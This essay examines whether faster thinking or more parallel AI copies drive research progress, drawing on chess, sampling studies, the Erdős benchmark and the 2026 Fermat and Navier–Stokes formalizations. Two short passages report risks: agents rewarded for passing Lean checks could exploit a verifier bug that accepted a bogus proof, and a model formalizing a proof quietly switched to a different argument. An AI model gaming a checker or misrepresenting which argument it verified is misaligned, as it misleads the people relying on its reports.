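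The extra time raised verbal scores by fewer than 10 points and mathematics scores by fewer than 30, on a scale from 200 to 800. The standard deviation on each part of the SAT is roughly 110 points, so even the larger gain was small compared with the usual differences between candidates. Stronger candidates tended to gain more, and those who scored 400 or below gained nothing. This pattern fits the idea that extra time helps people who have a workable approach and need to carry it out.

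In 2015 Frank Goldhammer, Johannes Naumann and Samuel Greiff reported more mixed results for harder puzzles, from 230 people who took Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. Each item is a grid of shapes with one missing, and the test-taker has to work out the grid's rules to choose the right shape. In general, the longer someone spent on an item, the less likely they were to get it right. This link was strongest for easy items and able people. It was weaker, and sometimes reversed, for difficult items and less able people. The researchers didn't assign the times at random, and people spend longer on items they find hard, so the result doesn't measure the effect of extra time. It does suggest that persistence helps more when an item combines several rules.

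We can infer little about research from these tests. A 1.5-fold speed-up is tiny compared with the factors discussed for AI. The test-takers also couldn't look anything up, learn a new method or sleep on a problem. A stuck mathematician can spend a year learning another field, and that year may improve every later step. The tests come closest to meeting the search model's assumption that judgement doesn't change, and in them the gains from extra time were modest.

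### Thinking time in chess

Chess offers better measurements, because players have ratings and computers can check their moves. In the Elo rating system, a player who is D points stronger than an opponent has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 per cent.

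Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon (1996) studied games that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played between 1985 and 1992 against teams of four to eight strong players at once. He had far less time for each move than in a tournament, but his typical performance was only about 100 points below his normal rating, still well above the level of most grandmasters playing with full time. Gobet and Simon concluded that his strength came more from recognising good moves than from looking ahead.

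Bruce Burns (2004) examined tournaments of blitz chess, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game, less than 5 per cent of the normal time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in players' ordinary ratings. But both players in a blitz game are short of time, so this shows that their ranking changes little, not that they play as well as they do in slow games. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) tested whether players do worse with less time by using a chess program to find blunders in hundreds of games by the same 23 grandmasters. The players made more blunders, and worse ones, in rapid games than in slow games. More time therefore improves a strong player's moves, but it rarely lets a much weaker player catch up.

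Chess programs show the effect of a much wider range of speeds. In 1982 Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other, varying only how far ahead they looked. Each extra half-move added roughly 200 rating points, though less at greater depths, and required several times as much searching. As in the search model, multiplying the amount of searching by a constant added a roughly constant amount of strength.

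Faster machines have greatly improved chess programs, but so has choosing more carefully which moves to examine. Deutsch overstates the role of the second when he writes that every improvement since Turing's first design in 1948 came from confining attention more narrowly to promising moves. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program on a mobile phone, examined fewer than 20,000 a second, about one ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate, yet it won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9.5 points out of 10 and a performance rating of about 2,900. The comparison is rough because its opponents were much weaker than Kasparov.

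DeepMind later played its program AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess, against Stockfish in a 1,000-game match. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. However, it did much more arithmetic on each position and ran on specialised chips, so the difference in computation was smaller than the thousandfold difference in positions. Some of what looks like better judgement was more computation on each position.

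Chess players know all the legal moves and can tell roughly who is ahead by counting the pieces. A chess program can also practise on millions of complete games and learn from each result. Researchers seldom have these advantages. For a conjecture that has been open for a century, there may be no comparable sign of progress and no supply of similar solved problems to practise on. Judgement would then be harder to acquire, but blind search would also be less productive. The chess results therefore support the search model in general, but they don't show how much search better judgement could replace in research.

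### Kasparov against the World

In 1999, Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 weaker players from over 75 countries. Each side had 24 hours per move, and the group played whichever move got the most votes. Four teenage experts recommended moves, which participants discussed in an online forum. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but he said he had put more effort into this game than into any other.

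Almost none of the people who voted on the World's moves against Kasparov would have troubled him alone. They did well together because participants shared long analyses and many of them learned to follow the best analysts. Voting alone doesn't explain their success, since most weak players overlook the same strong moves. The analyst they followed most was Irina Krush, a 15-year-old American player, whose suggestion on the tenth move led to a position not seen in earlier games. Near the end, one of her recommendations came too late to guide the vote, and the World chose an inferior move that made Kasparov's task much easier.

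One game can't show how much having many players helped the World. Kasparov also had a day for each move, both sides could use computers, and he later admitted reading the World's forum. The voters differed from each other far more than copies of one AI model would, so they were more likely to notice each other's mistakes. But the World had to commit to one move each turn, while a research group can follow several ideas at once and go back when one fails.

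## What faster thinking and more copies buy

The simplest way to use more copies of a model is to run them separately on the same problem and keep any correct answer. No copy has to wait for another.

### Many attempts at the same problems

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave several models up to 10,000 attempts per problem on mathematics and programming tasks. They measured coverage (equivalent to average pass@k), the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9 per cent with one attempt per bug and 56 per cent with 250. The best system of the time fixed 43 per cent with one attempt per bug.

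Those models are long out of date, but the shape of the curve is still useful. Coverage c after k attempts roughly followed

c = exp(a × kᵇ),

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to each model and task. A curve through the two SWE-bench results has a of about −1.84 and b of about −0.21. It predicts 27 per cent after five attempts, and the measured figure was 29.6. If the curve continued, getting from 56 to 83 per cent would take another 250-fold increase, to 62,500 attempts per bug.

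Progress is this slow because the problems vary widely in difficulty. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a few hundred attempts will almost certainly be enough. But suppose a set has 100 problems that the model solves once in ten attempts, 100 that it solves once in a hundred, 100 that it solves once in a thousand, and so on. Each tenfold increase in attempts then adds only about 100 solved problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) showed that the slow curve appears when enough problems have success rates close to zero. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) derived a similar curve from a model of memorisation.

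Extra attempts can sometimes replace a better model. Five attempts per bug with DeepSeek's model cost $10.80 for the whole set and fixed more bugs than single attempts with GPT-4o, which cost $39, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost $51. But the small Pythia models solved none of a set of competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts each, while Gemma-2B, also a small model, solved 7.1 per cent. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models had seen too little code in training, which more copies couldn't fix.

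### Picking out the right answer

Coverage is the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, even if nobody can tell which attempt is correct. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B's coverage rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 attempts to 98.4 per cent with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then chose one answer per problem, either by majority vote or with a second model that scored the attempts. With the best of these methods, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent over the same increase in attempts.

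Voting among a model's attempts fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If the model gives the right answer in 3 per cent of its attempts and a particular wrong answer in 20 per cent, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win. A program that checks each answer avoids this because it needs only one correct attempt.

The checker also has to be very accurate. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 is right, and the checker accepts one in every 1,000 wrong attempts. Out of 10,000 attempts it will accept about eleven, and about ten of those will be wrong. Software tests are often less accurate than this. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 per cent of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. In the competitive programming set, 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct.

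Lean is much more reliable, though it can also have bugs. In September 2026, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, showed Lean accepting a very short, bogus proof of the theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Such bugs matter more as the number of attempts grows, because agents rewarded for passing the check have more chances to stumble on one.

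### Copies that make the same mistakes

Copies of a model have the same parameters, so if one copy is very unlikely to produce the idea a problem needs, any other copy given the same instructions is just as unlikely to produce it.

Statisticians have a formula for how much similar errors weaken an average or a vote. If the errors of N voters have a correlation of ρ with each other, the group is worth about

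N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent voters. With ρ = 0.2, ten copies are worth 3.6 independent ones and a thousand are worth 5. Adding more can never take the total above 1/ρ, which is also 5.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, wrong answers picked at random would agree a third of the time.

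Developers can make copies less alike by giving them different instructions or reading material, or by showing each new copy the earlier attempts. Brown and colleagues did none of this, but they suggest it would improve the returns. However, copies that read each other's work have to communicate, and some have to wait for others.

### Work that can't be divided

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the part of a job that can't be divided limits the gain from extra processors. If that part takes a share s of the time and N workers divide the rest perfectly, the job goes faster by a factor of

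1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

Suppose 5 per cent of a 100-day job can't be divided among workers. Twenty workers finish it in 9.75 days, about ten times faster than one worker, and a hundred finish it about 17 times faster. Even a million workers would need five days for the indivisible part, so the job can never be done more than 20 times faster. Parallel efficiency, which is the speedup divided by the number of workers, falls from 51 per cent with 20 workers to 17 per cent with a hundred.

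Faster thinking raises this ceiling. If each worker thinks ten times faster, the five days shrink to half a day and the maximum gain rises from 20-fold to 200-fold, provided the work is all thinking.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of sudoku to show which tasks can't be divided. In an easy puzzle, several people could fill in many of the blanks at once. In a hard one, each blank depends on the others, so the solver has to follow a long chain of deductions. A hundred easy puzzles might take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but adding people speeds up only the easy ones.

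Formally, they call a problem "inherently serial" if no circuit of polynomial size can solve it with a depth that grows only like a power of log n. The cup shuffles are not serial in this sense, because a team can combine them in about log n rounds. A better example is a row of cells that switch on or off at each tick according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. For some rules, nobody knows a general way to find the thousandth row much faster than working out the rows before it. The claim that no shortcut exists depends on an unproved conjecture, as do the limits on a single pass through a transformer.

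Liu and colleagues argue that mathematical reasoning is serial too. They cite experiments on four sets of mathematics problems in which one long chain of thought beat a majority vote among shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. On a set of PhD-level science questions, voting stopped helping while longer chains kept improving. But voting is a poor way to use copies on problems that have a checker, so the experiments don't show that a long chain is better than many short attempts with a reliable way to pick the right one.

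The theory also has limits, most of which Liu and colleagues state. A problem can be serial in general even though most cases people meet are easy to divide, and an approximate answer may be good enough. In the hardest search problems, often including the search for a proof, the obstacle is the number of possibilities rather than the length of any one chain. A million copies can explore a million approaches at once, although each copy still has to work through its own approach in order.

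Speed is also harder to increase than the number of copies. An operator with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies, but each copy still generates its chain of thought one token at a time. Liu and colleagues call for processors that cut the delay at each step, such as chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, which keep data close to the circuits that process it.

### How research grows with the number of researchers

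Amdahl's law is about finishing one fixed job sooner. A research field has many jobs, and extra people can start new ones, so there is no fixed ceiling. Economists instead assume that each added researcher contributes less than the one before. In a common version of the research production function, output is proportional to

L^λ,

where L is the number of researchers and λ is usually between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. At λ = 0.5 they produce 41 per cent more, and at λ = 0.75 they produce 68 per cent more. The loss comes mainly from duplicated work, which economists call "stepping on toes".

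| Workers | Amdahl's law, 5% indivisible | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.0 | 1,000 | 32,000 |

One reported 2026 attempt on open mathematical problems used 10,000 agents, which would therefore count as 100 or 1,000 workers, depending on λ. Faster thinking doesn't bring the same loss, because it adds no colleagues who might duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, 100 researchers thinking at 100 times normal speed produce 1,000 times as much as one ordinary researcher, while 10,000 researchers at normal speed do the same total amount of thinking but produce only 100 times as much.

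Nobody has a good measurement of λ. Some estimates come from comparing companies' research spending with how many patents they obtain. In a 1993 paper, the economist Samuel Kortum cited values from 0.1 to 0.6. But patents are a crude measure of ideas, and companies that spend more on research also differ in other ways.

Long-run growth figures don't determine λ, because they also depend on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year and technology improves by a steady 1 per cent, we can infer only that λ is a quarter of β, which measures how steeply research gets harder as technology advances. A λ of 0.5 with a β of 2 fits these figures as well as a λ of 0.75 with a β of 3. Modellers therefore often choose λ by judgement.

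All these estimates are about people. Copies of one model might have a lower λ because they produce the same ideas, or a higher one because they can read each other's notes immediately and don't compete for credit.

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020). They divided the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as it had at the start. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth per researcher had fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth steady.

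Duplicated work may explain some of the decline. The calculation treats 18 times as many researchers as 18 times the input. If λ is 0.5, the effective input grew only about 4.2 times, so chip research became about four times harder, not 18 times.

These figures give little support to the quality claim, because they don't show whether fields are running out of problems that ordinary talent can solve. Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research effort as spending divided by the wages of highly skilled workers, which can't show how much a more gifted group would have achieved. If fields hired less able people as they grew, that could explain part of the decline, although such people would probably also have cost less. Chip makers kept up the pace for over 40 years, largely by adding researchers, so extra labour kept producing progress even as each person contributed less.

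### Giving people and agents more time

In 2024 METR used RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks such as making a program run faster, to test how AI agents and people use extra time. It compared 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts with attempts by agents built on models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and at 32 hours the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

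METR's 32-hour scores were the best results from several attempts totaling 32 hours, which for people meant four experts working eight hours each. The experts brought different backgrounds to the task, whereas the agents' attempts all came from the same model. Part of the human advantage at 32 hours may therefore have come from variety rather than better use of time.

Agents have since become much better at long tasks, as METR's time horizons show, and have solved open mathematical problems after days of work. These later tests didn't compare agents with human experts given the same tasks and hours, so they don't show whether people still gain more from extra time.

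### The Erdős problems at different budgets

The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions. In August 2026 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues them, chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially difficult and interesting. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each. The model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, without human help, within 72 hours of work and $300 of computing. GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

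In further runs, Astra solved one of the two problems that only it had solved in all six attempts and the other in all four, usually for less than $250. Any other model that was as good at these problems would almost certainly have solved them too, so the two-problem difference at a fixed budget is very unlikely to be luck and reflects a better model.

The further runs had larger budgets and varied set-ups. Astra solved five of the 68 across all its attempts. Those attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

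| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 is probably the oldest that Erdős left open, dating from 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that for any fraction, however small, the largest member of a large enough set can be less than that fraction of 2ⁿ.

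A pricing mistake in the benchmark run helps separate the effect of a larger budget from that of more attempts. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI calculated costs using a cheaper model's prices, and Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Astra solved problem 1 during this run, but the solution didn't count because it cost $405, which was over the limit. It needed only a larger budget. On problem 548, one attempt failed after costing more than $545 and another succeeded for $363, so a second try mattered more than extra money. The only success on problem 571 cost more than any attempt in the benchmark run, so it may have needed both.

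The three extra solutions cost roughly $200,000, or about $67,000 each, compared with about $10,000 for each of the first two. Repeated attempts barely helped on most of the other problems. Astra made 172 attempts on 56 of them, between two and five per problem, and solved none. If each attempt had even a 2 per cent chance of success, all 172 would fail only about one time in 32.

Repeated attempts are a practical way to solve a problem if the model succeeds once in ten tries, and perhaps even if it succeeds once in a thousand. At $500 an attempt, a thousand attempts cost half a million dollars. If the chance of success is one in a million, the cost rises to half a billion dollars, and a better model is almost certainly cheaper. The results don't show which of the 56 problems are practical to solve by repetition.

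When Astra solved a problem more than once, it often repeated an argument, so the copies produced less variety than the number of attempts suggests. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged its two disproofs of problem 1 to be essentially the same. Its six disproofs of problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, and so did its four proofs of problem 126.

Some failures may also have come from the work of writing proofs in Lean. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an 18-page AI proof about another Erdős problem grew to 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that wasn't yet in Lean's library. A model could have the right idea but run out of money before it finished writing the proof. More time or more copies would help in such cases.

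By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. At least five of the newly solved problems must be ones that Astra had repeatedly failed to solve. Some combination of better models and more computing was evidently enough to solve them. But the solvers weren't working under Epoch's fixed budget, so the list doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

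### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Copies are most useful when people already know how to solve a problem and only have to carry out the work. For example, Andrew Wiles published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, but it relied on so much earlier mathematics that experts expected a full version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to take years.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a formal proof of the theorem in 11 days, from 7 to 17 August 2026. The proof has about 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents produced about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 per intermediate theorem. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would have needed almost two years to produce that many.

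The agents followed a published, simplified version of Wiles's argument. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents still had to reason, because published proofs leave out many steps. On the third day, for example, one agent found a mistake in another's plan, and the other agent dropped that approach.

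In the Xena Project's *FLT* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a separate effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, reported that he had compiled Claude's code and run an independent checker on it without finding a problem. He thinks mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the theorem from this work, since hardly anyone doubted Wiles's proof. His own project has £1 million over five years, but the two efforts aren't a direct comparison of people with machines. He is working on a more modern proof and an explanation that people can read, while Claude's code isn't yet good enough for Lean's main library and reuses some of his project's files.

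The work divided unusually well because Lean lets a proof use a theorem that hasn't been proved yet. Once the agents had written down the exact statement of an intermediate theorem, one agent could use it in a later step while another was still proving it. An agent could have built on a false statement, so other agents usually checked each statement before work on it began.

The agents greatly overestimated how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three more weeks to finish a major part of the argument, a result by the mathematician Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening.

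More copies weren't enough. In Anthropic's first attempts, the agents soon lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated each other's work, according to Columbia DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026). The run succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of which theorems depend on which and lets agents search for results others have already proved. In the research production function, better organisation raised λ. The published proof of Fermat's Last Theorem supplied most of that map in advance, but on an open problem the agents would also have to work out which intermediate theorems belong on it.

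## Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills: problems where people had marked out a route

People had already mapped part of the route for two of the open problems that OpenAI's models took on in 2026. Both are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million since 2000. On the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about fluids, two mathematicians had developed a method that fell short of answering the prize question. On the Yang–Mills problem, which is about the theory behind particle physics, one researcher had left a huge research programme unfinished. The remaining work might have been mostly labour, or it might have needed a new idea.

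### Fluids that speed up without limit

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid such as water or air:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and moment, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity, or internal friction, and f is any outside force, such as a propeller's push. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as it moves, and the right side is the sum of the forces on it. The second equation means that the fluid is incompressible. If the viscosity is zero, these become the Euler equations.

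Mathematicians want to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. If it doesn't, the speed at some point becomes infinite after a finite time, which is called a blow-up or singularity. A real fluid can't do this, so a blow-up would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

If a flow with no outside force satisfies the equations, so does a copy shrunk to a hundredth of its size, with every speed multiplied by 100 and everything happening in a ten-thousandth of the time. The copy has only a hundredth of the energy. Total energy is the main quantity that mathematicians can control, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, and it doesn't prevent a flow from squeezing into ever smaller, faster whirls. Viscosity smooths out small whirls, but under this rescaling its effect grows exactly as fast as the effect of the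 fluid's own motion, so neither necessarily dominates. In two dimensions the rescaling leaves the energy unchanged, and mathematicians settled that case decades ago.

Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, which can be solved by proving any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, either in infinite space or in a space that repeats periodically. Under statements C and D, some flow breaks down in one of these settings, possibly with a smooth outside force acting on it.

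The problem is still hard when a force is allowed, because the force must be smooth, meaning it can be differentiated any number of times, even at the moment of blow-up. Anyone can write down a flow that blows up, put it into the equations and calculate the force that would produce it, but that force usually blows up too. For the force to be smooth, the large terms in the equations have to cancel almost perfectly.

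### A cascade of ever smaller layers

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa built such flows layer by layer in *Blow-up for the incompressible 3D-Euler equations* (2023). Córdoba works at the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and Martínez-Zoroa was his doctoral student.

The first layer is a large flow that moves inward along one axis and outward along another near a central point. The second layer, at that point, is a whirl so small that the first layer acts on it as a simple stretching flow. Stretching makes the whirl spin faster, as skaters do when they pull in their arms. In the simplified equation that the construction starts from, the spin along the stretching axis grows like eᵗ, so it is about 150 times stronger after five units of time. The second layer then produces its own stretching flow around the central point, which is stronger than the first layer's and can stretch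 a third, still smaller layer.

Because each layer stretches the next one harder, the stages can get shorter. If each stage took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would finish within twice the time of the first. At that moment the velocity changes infinitely sharply at the central point, which counts as a blow-up for the Euler equations even if the speed stays finite.

The simplified equation ignores the effect of each small whirl on itself. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa chose whirls for which most of this effect cancels, and added the rest to the outside force. Each layer's share of the force is smooth, but the sum of infinitely many shares need not be. Suppose a layer of width w adds a ripple about w^1.5 high to the force. The ripple's slope is then about w^0.5, and its curvature about 1/w^0.5.

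| Width of the layer | Height of the ripple | Slope | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 100 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹² | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

As the layers shrink, the slopes approach zero but the curvatures grow without limit, so the total force can be differentiated once but not twice. The 2023 result has almost exactly this degree of smoothness, far less than the prize requires.

With Fan Zheng, they added some viscosity to the construction in *Finite time blow-up for the hypodissipative Navier Stokes equations with a force* (2024). "Hypodissipative" means the viscosity is weaker than in the real equations. That left two gaps, the rough force and the weakened viscosity.

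Most other mathematicians instead followed a computer-assisted approach, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. It grew out of a 2013 study by Thomas Hou and Guo Luo, who simulated a fluid in a cylinder whose two halves spin in opposite directions. In September 2025, a team from several universities and Google DeepMind used neural networks to find blow-ups in simpler fluid equations. Spektrum's *Millennium-Problem* reported that Emil Wiedemann, a mathematician outside the team, called this one of the most promising approaches but thought the goal was still a very long way off.

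One member of that team, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, then took up the layered method with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They used AI models from several companies, including OpenAI. Progress was slow for most of a year, but by 22 August 2026 they had closed the first gap with a Lean-verified proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can blow up under a smooth force.

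Experts disagreed about whether solving the rest of the problem needed a new idea. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, saw no fundamental obstacle to extending the methods to Navier–Stokes, and said he wouldn't be surprised if enough computing power and AI help achieved it. Camilla Nobili of the University of Surrey thought repeating the existing techniques wouldn't be enough, because friction tends to keep a flow smooth. RMF24's *AI pomogła zbliżyć się do rozwiązania słynnego problemu matematycznego* relayed both views from New Scientist.

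### A hundred agents, then ten thousand

By then OpenAI had already made its own attempt. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how it began on 1 September, after staff heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI had been training a new internal model, more capable than GPT-6 Astra, since 28 August. It used groups of agents running on that model to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI drew on his and Alpöge's unpublished work, but OpenAI denies doing so.

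One of the easier problems was whether solutions of the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and produced a proof that they can. This goes further than Buckmaster and Alpöge's August result, and it surprised OpenAI's staff.

*Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing* (Zheng, 2026) is an exposition of the proof. Like the 2023 method, the proof adds ever finer layers to a smooth flow, but it removes the remainder that the earlier method left in the force. For a layer with ripples of frequency k, it adds a series of corrections, each roughly k times smaller than the last. Each correction is also rougher, so the number of corrections, N, can grow only slowly with k. The remainder is then about k^(−cN) in size, where c is a fixed positive number.

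This is far smaller than the w^1.5 in the ripple example. With k = 10⁶, c = 1 and N = 20, the remainder is about 10⁻¹²⁰. Differentiating it ten times multiplies it by about 10⁶⁰, leaving a harmless 10⁻⁶⁰. Because the remainder is so small, a final correction can remove it exactly, and each layered flow then satisfies the Euler equations with no force. These flows grow sharper without limit as the proof adds layers. The limiting flow therefore cannot stay smooth, because if it did, it would have to stay close to them.

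Zheng points to earlier work that used parts of this method, including a layered construction for fluids in porous material that kept the outside source smooth. The agents could therefore build on published techniques. Combining them into a proof that needs no force was still a substantial advance. The work took about 5,000 agent-hours, roughly as many hours as one mathematician works in two and a half years.

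OpenAI's staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof. They had already told some groups of agents to try proving that flows stay smooth and others to try proving that flows can break down. They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. They switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.

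On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 agents produced a proof of statements C and D. In the proof's solution, a fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex spirals inward and stretches into a long thread, which shrinks as it speeds up so that its energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce and verify a Lean version of the proof.

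The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. A mathematician thinking at 100 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 11,000 years to produce that many words. The comparison is very rough, since a token of model output and a word of human thought may represent very different amounts of reasoning. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that all 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across the problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. Navier–Stokes would account for about $6.5 million of that.

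### Why the run can't separate scale from quality

Using 10,000 agents was only one of the differences from earlier attempts, so it may not fully explain the result. The agents ran on a better model than anyone outside OpenAI had, and the model improved during the run. They also started from a new proof about the Euler equations, and people chose the target, wrote the prompts and arranged for the groups to share ideas. The rumours may also have helped, because they suggested that a Millennium problem was within reach.

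The efforts on these equations differ in too many ways to show what each ingredient contributed.

| Date | Who did the work | Equations | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | two mathematicians | Euler | differentiable once |
| August 2026 | two mathematicians with AI models | Euler | smooth |
| September 2026 | about 100 agents, 50 hours | Euler | none |
| September 2026 | about 10,000 agents, up to 88 hours | Navier–Stokes | smooth |

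The Navier–Stokes group used up to 880,000 agent-hours, 176 times as many as the Euler group, but nobody tried Navier–Stokes with 100 agents or with an older model. If 100 agents on the same model could have found the proof in a year, which is about the same number of agent-hours, the extra copies only saved time. It could also be true that the better model was essential, meaning that 10,000 agents running on GPT-6 Astra would have failed however long they worked.

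A cleaner test would give several models the same starting material and vary the number of agents for each. The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark did something similar on a small scale by giving five models the same budget, and found a difference in quality. OpenAI was trying to solve a problem, not run an experiment, so it had no reason to hold anything fixed.

Córdoba recalled that ten years earlier "nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes", so deciding to look for one was itself an important step. To build one, he and Martínez-Zoroa then found a method that most of their field wasn't using. In Quanta Magazine, Fefferman called them the heroes of the story. "It would have been nice to do this ourselves," said Martínez-Zoroa. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) also describes the paper as joint work by mathematicians and AI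 models.

The agents therefore worked on a problem where the main strategy already existed and very few people had pursued it. This fits Tao's view that the remaining work was largely a matter of effort. But the work wasn't necessarily routine, since the people who knew the method best had been unable to handle the smooth force and full viscosity. The Navier–Stokes result is good evidence that AI systems can extend a human strategy further than its inventors had managed, but weak evidence about whether AI systems could have found the strategy themselves.

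### What the checks cover

Lean verified a formal proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up under a smooth force, but not the paper that OpenAI published alongside it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two and finds that they differ.

They first use a simple example to show how this can happen. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a version in Lean. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but Astra returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)². An AI system that keeps revising until Lean accepts the result may fix an error or switch to another argument, and Lean cannot compare the result with the original.

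In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma controls the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5. The paper and the code also use different arguments to bound a term involving the fluid's pressure, and they reach different bounds. The first discrepancy may well be harmless, since a proof about infinitely smooth functions can often use one more derivative. The second shows that at least part of the formal proof does not follow the paper's proof.

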